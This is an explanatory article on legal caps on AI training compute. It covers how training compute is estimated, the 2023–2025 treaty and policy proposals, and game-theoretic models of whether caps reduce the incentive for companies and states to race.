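# Hard caps on training compute and the incentive to race in AI development

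## Training compute, caps and what an AI race can win

A hard cap on training compute is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whatever safeguards the developer has in place. Such caps have been proposed since 2023, mainly to stop companies from building systems that nobody could control. Advocates also argue that a cap would weaken the incentive to race. Companies and states hurry because each expects to gain a great deal by getting ahead, and a limit that applies to all of them restricts how far ahead anyone can get. The prize of the race is what a competitor gains by getting ahead, beyond what it would gain if all arrived together. There is still disagreement over whether a cap shrinks that prize, merely postpones it, or pushes the competition towards something the cap does not count.

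### Counting operations

A cap on training compute limits the total number of arithmetic steps that chips carry out in training a model, though "compute" can also mean the hardware itself. The steps are usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) likens the total to the distance a car travels. A cap on the total does not limit speed, so a small cluster of chips running for a year can use up the same allowance as a large one running for a month.

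Developers often don't disclose the total compute used in training. Outsiders then estimate it from the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, how long the chips ran, and utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. *Estimation*, a method guide from the AI research nonprofit Epoch AI, works through the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model. Its developer reported about 2,500 V100-days, the number of Nvidia V100 chips multiplied by the days they ran. At 86,400 seconds per day, that is 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, perfect utilization would have given 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Chips in large runs lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed. At 30 percent, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

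Reversing the same calculation shows how long a training run would take. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the Nvidia H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Analysts express other hardware in "H100-equivalents". At 40 percent utilization, ten thousand H100s would take about fifteen days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders who don't know what hardware was used can instead estimate training compute from the model's design. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each piece of text it processes: two to produce an output and four to work out the correction. Either method can be far off if its inputs are guesses. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction on its best-documented figures and about a thirtyfold error on its most speculative ones. It cites OpenAI's GPT-4 as a speculative case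 because that estimate rests on secondhand reports.

A law also has to define which computation counts. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The European Union's AI Act, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The definition can change which of two models counts as using more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final training than on GPT-4.5's, but probably more on its development as a whole, including experiments.

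### Why developers want more of it

The demand for chips rests on scaling laws, which relate the compute spent on training to a model's error in predicting unseen data. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, the error falls smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The dispute matters for predicting abilities, but neither side denies that larger runs have produced stronger models.

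OpenAI's president suggested in 2026 that if the leading laboratories keep improving at roughly the same pace, the one with the most compute will eventually win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that technology leaders generally believe those with the most computing power will build the most advanced systems and take the largest share of the profit. People raising money for data centers have reason to say this. Still, these are the competitors' stated beliefs, and the incentive to race depends on what they believe.

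Some evidence suggests that they overstate it. xAI pre-trained its Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* mentions one suspected reason, that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own measurements of pre-training show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training, the later phase that shapes a model's behavior, and from the shift to reasoning models. The same measurements show a large gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so pre-training has lately mattered a good deal again, although the philosopher Toby Ord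 suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement.

### The scale of frontier training

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by the reckoning of Epoch AI, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, among them these:

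| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported hardware and duration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and size of dataset |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models |
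| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware, xAI's statements |
| o3 | OpenAI | No figure | Above 10^25 by inference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | No figure | Above 10^25 by inference |

The list has no developer-reported compute figures for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of compute based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not attempt them for reasoning models such as o3, because the extra computation these models use when answering distorts the comparison. The public information can be a single remark, such as Anthropic telling a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

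The record for the largest publicly known training run seems to have stalled. Grok 4 already held it in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Grok 4 still held it in Epoch AI's summary a year later, when fivefold annual growth should have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have used their new chips for other things, or they may have made larger runs and published nothing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, looked for reliable estimates of training compute for recent models and found none.

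Existing hardware could support larger training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that this one site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. Using the GPT-4 estimate above, that is more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, close to the compute used to train Grok 4. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

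### Tests, thresholds and caps

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a network. This is closer to what regulators worry about than the number of operations used to train it. But testers need a model to examine, so the developer has already spent the money and built the system by the time they start. Testers may also miss abilities that appear only in use.

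A compute threshold imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but does not forbid those models. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and requires developers above it to take extra steps such as evaluating the model and monitoring incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it, and California's governor vetoed a bill based on the same number. Pistillo and colleagues favor thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts and because thresholds spare small companies and universities. They treat a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and warn against making it an end in itself. A threshold changes the race rather little, because a developer that meets its obligations may train as large a model as it can afford.

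A hard cap removes that option, so compute has to be a much more reliable measure of a model's danger. If it is a poor measure for a particular model, a threshold leads to needless paperwork or a missed inspection, while a cap bans a harmless model or leaves a dangerous one legal.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of capping training compute reached a wide audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. The open letter had just asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky (2023) asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use in training, with no exemption for armed forces, and to lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient.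 He also wanted them to track every AI chip sold and, as a last resort, bomb a data center that broke the ban.

Yudkowsky wanted a ban to prevent human extinction, and he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. Yet he saw that the ban could not look like a bid for advantage, so China would have to see that the United States was giving up the technology too. The threat of force drew the sharpest objections. In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post of extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed the treaty, and that this could hardly be called enforcing it. Another replied that states already treat the spread of nuclear weapons in much this way.

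Later in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the idea into a draft treaty, which Miotti worked on with Akash Wasil. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to show that they follow safety rules above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. In the terms used above, the higher threshold is a hard cap and the lower one a compute threshold. Both were strict even for 2023. GPT-4, already on the market, had used about twenty times the compute the cap allowed, and even ImageGPT would have fallen under the safety rules. The parties would review the cap at least once a year, because better algorithms would make it possible to train dangerous systems with less compute. Two later drafts, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and by the Machine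 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set their own levels.

The preamble of Miotti's treaty lists eliminating race dynamics, between countries and between corporations, as one of its purposes. It does not explain how the cap would do this, and a separate article leaves the arms race to future negotiations. The treaty enters into force once two states have ratified it, so it could begin with most competitors outside. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, a format that Epoch AI describes as typical of models trained before 2019. Read literally, this definition might leave much of modern training uncounted.

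### The argument against racing, step by step

Written out in full, the case that a cap weakens the incentive to race has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Capability depends on training compute, so nobody can build a much stronger model without a much larger training run.
2. The cap binds every rival, including governments and their armed forces.
3. Rivals can see a breach in time to respond.
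4. Therefore nobody can win more than the cap allows.
5. Therefore nobody needs to hurry for fear of a rival.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim and the most vulnerable of the five. If developers can get the same capability from less compute, they have reason to race for better methods. Research on algorithmic efficiency tests the premise directly. Pistillo and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months. Further tests come from reasoning models, which gain ability after pre-training and while answering, and from Chinese developers, who compete with less compute under American export controls.

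Premise 2 depends on whom a treaty covers and where it sets the ceiling, and the drafts by Aguirre and MIRI bear on both questions. The naval and missile treaties of the twentieth century offer a historical test, because they show what states did when a treaty limited one kind of weapon but not others. Premise 3 depends on whether inspectors could find the data centers, determine how many chips each one holds, and tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same machines.

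The inference to step 4 is weaker than it appears. A cap limits how strong a model can be, but a company can also win by serving more customers or running more copies, neither of which requires a larger training run. If the cap is above the level of present models, companies can also still race to reach it, and the first to do so may profit before the others arrive. A model of three competing companies provides a way to test how much a cap changes what each has to gain.

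Step 5 depends on what rivals believe about one another. A government that suspects a secret training run has much the same reason to hurry as one that has found it. A cap that everyone expects to collapse creates almost as much pressure, because each side will prepare for the collapse. The proposals of late 2026, some of which would limit capability rather than compute, test whether another kind of limit could give rivals more confidence than a cap on training operations.

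## How a cap changes the incentive to race: a model of three companies

A prize for finishing first becomes dangerous when competitors can finish sooner by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so more safety lowers it, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

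Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one third, and the race ends in disaster two times out of three. With e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls to one third. The teams take more care in the second case because losing is less bad for them, even though the technology is the same.

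Advocates of a cap hope for the same effect, but the teams in this model choose only once, and the model doesn't include time. Studying how a cap affects the pace of development requires adding dates to the model.

### The payoff and the odds of winning

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share x of its compute for research on stronger models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Putting more compute into research on stronger models ends the takeoff period sooner. In Gan's calibration, it also adds danger, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a company that moves faster reaches each level of capability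 with less of it.

A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three hoped to gain. Each company therefore maximizes

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- H is the cumulative hazard, averaged over the companies, so that e^(−H) is the probability of getting through without a catastrophe.
- T is the month in which the company completes the takeoff, and r is the monthly rate at which it discounts later gains.
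- Π is the commercial prize for the winner, and p is the company's probability of winning it.
- B is the value of the business that the company has at the end, whether it wins or not.

A company's probability p of winning the prize is e^(−κT), where T is its arrival time in months, divided by the sum of the same expression for all the companies. κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. At κ = 0 all the companies have the same chance, and at a very high κ the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were tied.

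### When a company accepts a month's delay

A company would agree to a month's delay only if the delay removed enough danger. Gan writes V for the amount by which one more month lowers the cumulative hazard, H. If V is 1 percent, H falls by 0.01.

A company that waits a month loses r through discounting. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of companies and π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. In return, the month removes hazard, but the company's own systems account for only one Nth of the industry's total, so its delay removes only V/N. Setting the loss equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

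V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3 and r = 0.25 percent a month, Nr is 0.75 percent. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the contest adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company refuses any delay that removes less than about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set one research share for all three companies, one of them would win the prize whatever the pace, and they would count the whole hazard. They would then accept any delay that removed more than r, or 0.25 percent a month, which is 1/33 of the threshold when they race.

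These hurdles lead to very different outcomes:

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
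| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is further from a total halt to capability research than it seems, because each company's stock of chips doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of the stock is more computing power than the whole company had at the start. Unlike a hard cap, a limit set as a share of the stock loosens as chips accumulate.

### Why audits do not slow these companies

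On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race because it changes none of the terms in the racing condition, such as how much a company gains from a month's lead.

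Audits could still make development safer. In a rough test, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put all their remaining compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the probability to 4.1 percent. Restraint by a single company achieves slightly less than the larger safety share does on its own. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

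### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls his inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in the pacing proposals of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, and he sets κ to produce that result. He acknowledges that the contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from that choice. The calculation does show that if companies race this hard despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to shared risk cannot be the only reasons.

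The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the calculation removes the contest before or after making companies count all the hazard that their own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing risk and the common-rule risk. Removing it second closes the last 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The figures differ so much because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

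The contest also matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the companies choose the assumed research share, because discounting and shared hazard already push them past it. This is a problem for the model because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right input may well be higher, but readers who think the danger is low cannot use this model to blame the prize.

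The companies in the model also earn no money from customers during the race. Real companies have this income, which could either reduce the pressure to finish first or give them a second reason to hurry.

### Three places to put a ceiling

Gan models limits on shares of compute, not a cap on the size of a training run. The conclusions below come from applying his formula to a hard cap, which his paper does not do. They depend on where the cap lies relative to the prize.

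If the ceiling lies below the capability needed to win the prize, no company can win it and a month's lead is worth nothing. The contest term disappears, and the hurdle drops from 8.25 to 0.75 percent a month. Advocates of a cap have this case in mind, but it requires companies to believe that the cap will last. Suppose each company sees an even chance that the cap will collapse and somebody will win the prize after all. The expected prize is then half as large. In the calibration, Π is three times B, so halving it lowers π from one half to one third and reduces the contest term by only a third, from 7.5 to 5 points.

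The prize may instead go to whichever company reaches the cap first, for example because customers stay with the first company to offer the best model the law allows. The cap then shortens the race, but the companies race just as hard unless the prize is smaller than it would be without a cap.

Such a cap could still reduce the danger, depending on its height. Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of his capability scale. With a cap halfway up the scale, companies racing at the assumed pace would reach it after about 15 months, with a 29 percent risk of catastrophe along the way. His model also includes the danger of keeping a powerful system in use, which fades only as safety research catches up. Extending his hazard formula with capability frozen at the cap gives a total risk of about 62 percent. A cap at the start of the takeoff period gives about 3 percent. Comparing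 these figures with the 75 percent risk without a cap is somewhat unfair to the cap, because Gan assumes that all danger ends once the takeoff is complete. Even so, a cap that companies can race toward for a year or more seems to reduce the risk much less than a low one.

Capability may also keep growing when training compute is fixed. Progress in the model depends on research compute and research productivity, and productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period as AI does more of the work. A cap on individual training runs limits neither of these. Companies could use their remaining chips to experiment with better methods, and a month's lead gained that way is worth as much as one gained through a larger run. The prize and the value of a head start would then be unchanged, and companies would compete through research instead.

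Limiting research compute as well would help, but the delay would be less than proportional to the cut. In the calibration, halving a company's research share from 50 to 25 percent delays its arrival from 18 months to only 22. The delay is short because research has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace, and because the stock of chips keeps growing. A fixed limit on total research compute would cause a longer delay because it would stop that compute from growing.

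### When a limit raises total spending

A cap can also make competition more intense. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists who compete for a government favor. The one who spends more wins, and neither gets any money back. This is called an all-pay auction, and it is also a standard model of research contests, because the loser of a technology race doesn't recover its budget either.

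If a favor is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 60 to the weaker one, the model's formulas give average spending of 30 and 18 without a cap, for a total of 48. The weaker lobbyist holds back because the stronger one can always outbid it, which lets the stronger one hold back too. With a cap of 28 each, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid a rival that spends the full 28, so both spend that amount. The total rises to 56, and the weaker lobbyist's chance of winning rises from 30 to 50 percent. In this example, caps between 24 and 30 raise total spending, lower caps reduce it, and higher caps leave it unchanged.

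With more than two competitors, a cap may also lead some to spend who would otherwise have spent nothing. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a moderate cap makes lobbying more worthwhile and so increases the number of lobbies. Evidence from American states is consistent with this. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner.

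The result would apply to AI only if the rivals were unequal in strength and at least one could still win the prize under the cap, since otherwise they would have nothing to bid for. The cap would also have to be low enough to hold back the leader but high enough that the prize justifies matching it. A company that has given up on matching the largest training runs might well be able to afford one at the cap. Several such companies could re-enter the race, each spending up to the cap. Adding companies also makes the conditions for delay harder to meet in Gan's model.

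Competitors may also compete in more than one way. In a 2006 reply to critics, Che and Gale model lobbyists who compete with both money and effort. The stronger lobbyist is better at raising money and relies on it more, so a cap on money restricts that lobbyist more than the weaker one. The gap between them narrows, both compete harder, and the total they put in, counting both money and effort, rises even though the cap works as intended. Training compute resembles the money in this model, and research on better methods resembles the effort. The comparison depends on whether the leading companies owe their lead mainly to large training runs.

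*Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), however, changes one assumption, so that the politician also cares which policy wins and does not simply reward the higher spender. A tighter cap then always lowers total contributions once it binds. Buyers of AI services are also influenced by things other than raw capability, such as price and habit. A badly placed cap may therefore raise total spending, but this should not be expected of every cap.

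### Capping the prize instead of the effort

Governments or companies could limit the winner's gains from the race instead of capping the training compute that competitors use. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a pledge by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. The paper adds this pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the winner gives away a share τ of its gains, and companies regard the donation as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

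With half the gains pledged and d = 0.4, the factor is 0.625. For three teams that know one another's capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula then gives a 61 percent probability of disaster instead of 75 percent. If the teams pledged everything, they would have no reason to cut safety. A smaller prize also lowers the risk in Gan's model. Reducing the prize's share of the stakes from one half to one quarter, with κ unchanged, brings research down to about 8 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe down to 49 percent.

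He also finds that if every company published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

A limit on the prize applies however the winner got ahead, so companies cannot escape it by switching from larger training runs to better algorithms. But unlike a cap, which binds companies before anyone has won, a pledge to limit the prize comes due when the winner may be powerful enough to ignore it. Bova and colleagues recognize this problem and reply that companies gain enough from such a pledge to look for credible ways of making it.

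A pledge to share profits does little to reduce governments' incentive to race, because they fear domination by a rival more than lost income. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the best humans at every kind of mental work) could dominate the others. If governments shared that doubt, they would have less reason to race even without a treaty.

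### When companies hold back without a rule

Companies might also slow down on their own if they are frightened enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β.

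The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is, compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below it, both firms are better off racing, and pacing cannot last. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is roughly what a firm gains by racing against a rival that always races. If the hazard is above it, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because even against such a rival a firm does better by holding back for a while. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

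Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. If its rival were determined to race, it would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. Racing is therefore a firm's better choice only if the other firm races too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual picture of an AI race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and dispute, racing is better whatever the other side does. Between the cutoffs, a cap could thus work mainly by changing what each firm expects of the other, with little need for punishment. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, every firm would gain by breaking the cap, and only inspection and penalties could maintain it.

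Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that information makes a race more dangerous. In their example of three teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 67 to 75 percent when the teams learn one another's capabilities. But these teams have no agreement to protect and no chance to respond to a breach, so a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care. When firms can respond, early knowledge of a breach deters cheating. If inspectors learned of a forbidden training run only when the company released the model,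 the company could build a lead for as long as it kept the model in-house.

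## Two draft caps: Anthony Aguirre's ceilings and MIRI's treaty

How much a cap reduces racing depends on how high it is set, and the caps in two drafts from 2025 differ by a factor of a thousand. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter, would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest publicly known run. MIRI, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, would cap them at 10^24 FLOP, the same level as Miotti's cap. Both drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of mental work.

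### Aguirre's two limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that companies are racing because they hope to replace workers with AI, and labor costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. Governments hope for a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and fear that a rival will get it first. Aguirre thinks both are wrong about what they would gain, because nobody could control a superintelligence and the winner would lose power to it. If governments came to believe this, they would have little reason to race even without a cap. The cap is meant for governments that have decided not to build superintelligence but don't trust one another to keep to that decision.

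*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets out two limits. The first caps the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP. The second caps a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, which Aguirre equates to roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach the first limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Reasoning models are the main test of whether the speed limit works, because they can become more capable by using more computation as they run.

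Aguirre calls the scheme a "gate closure", because it would shut the gate to superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example in four steps:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses chips made there. The government urges other countries to do the same and tells them that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
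2. Within about a year, companies operating in the US must register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers must build controls into their hardware, and any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to go on computing.
3. The US, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement. They set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and restrict the supply of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
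4. The chips report their use directly to the agency, and the limits it agrees with the signatories become law in their countries. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can guarantee that their systems are safe.

The conditional pause in the first step suits a government that fears losing its lead, because that government can resume training as soon as others refuse to follow. But the Chinese government could hardly treat such a pause as a lasting commitment.

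### What counts towards the cap

Aguirre's definition of training compute is much broader than the usual one. It includes every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation and the computation behind any other AI models that supplied material, however far back.

Fine-tuning therefore adds to the original model's total. A developer that spent 2 × 10^26 FLOP fine-tuning a model trained with 9 × 10^26 would break the cap, even though neither run would do so alone. When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, the stronger model's compute also counts toward its total. A small model distilled from one at the cap would be illegal, however little compute its own training used. Without this rule, a developer could transfer the abilities gained in a huge run to a model with little compute counted toward the cap.

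Two exceptions can leave more compute uncounted. If a developer trains several models and people choose one of them, the discarded trials do not count. A company could run a hundred experiments of 10^26 FLOP each, ten times the cap in all, and report only the run it kept. The cap thus leaves out most of the research compute that, in Gan's model, drives progress. The chain of counted compute also ends wherever a person has significantly changed the material. A developer might argue that its staff had edited synthetic training data so heavily that the compute used to generate it no longer counts.

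### The promise of assurance

Aguirre wants the limits to be hard and unambiguous so that each side can check the other. The US and China must first decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. A verified agreement then assures them that their rivals are not secretly building it. He does not claim that a treaty could restrain a great power that badly wanted the technology, and notes that the record of such attempts isn't good. He gives the example of cloned soldiers, which don't exist because armies chose not to create them.

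The assurance extends only to what the cap covers. Keep the Future Human concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent highly disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low. Two companies could each be certain the other was below 10^27 FLOP and still race to be the first to replace office workers.

For this reason, Aguirre adds legal liability. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, broadly general and highly intelligent would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Developers could avoid the stricter rules by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow, or by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. Liability would reduce what a company expects to gain from building AGI first, much as a pledge to give away windfall profits would, but it would do little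 to restrain a government that wants AGI for its armed forces.

### MIRI's thresholds and council

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published MIRI's draft treaty in November 2025, complete with articles and commentary. Its rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training compute | Rule |
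|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code and data, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |

The limit on post-training also covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody could recall the downloaded copies, but the treaty could stop people from greatly improving them. The draft also avoids the counting problem in Miotti's treaty, which defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers would count operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in whatever format they used, and take the higher total.

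An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the US and China as its only initial members. Every active decision would need the consent of both, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The technical body could also exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, so the cap is slightly less hard than the table suggests.

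With the vetoes, neither power can be outvoted, which should make the treaty easier to sign. The vetoes also let either power block a lower threshold after algorithms have improved, or refuse an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the technical body collects and by leaving their intelligence services free to investigate. A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project may also act alone, first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage or military force.

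### Why the level is so low

MIRI would rather limit models' capabilities than their training compute, but a capability test would come too late to stop a dangerous model from existing. Scaling laws don't solve this problem by forecasting capabilities before training, because nobody can reliably translate the error they predict into practical abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

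Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so MIRI concludes that the cap should be well below the present frontier. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. MIRI also suspects that the best models are close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological weapons, and AI systems may be able to do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years.

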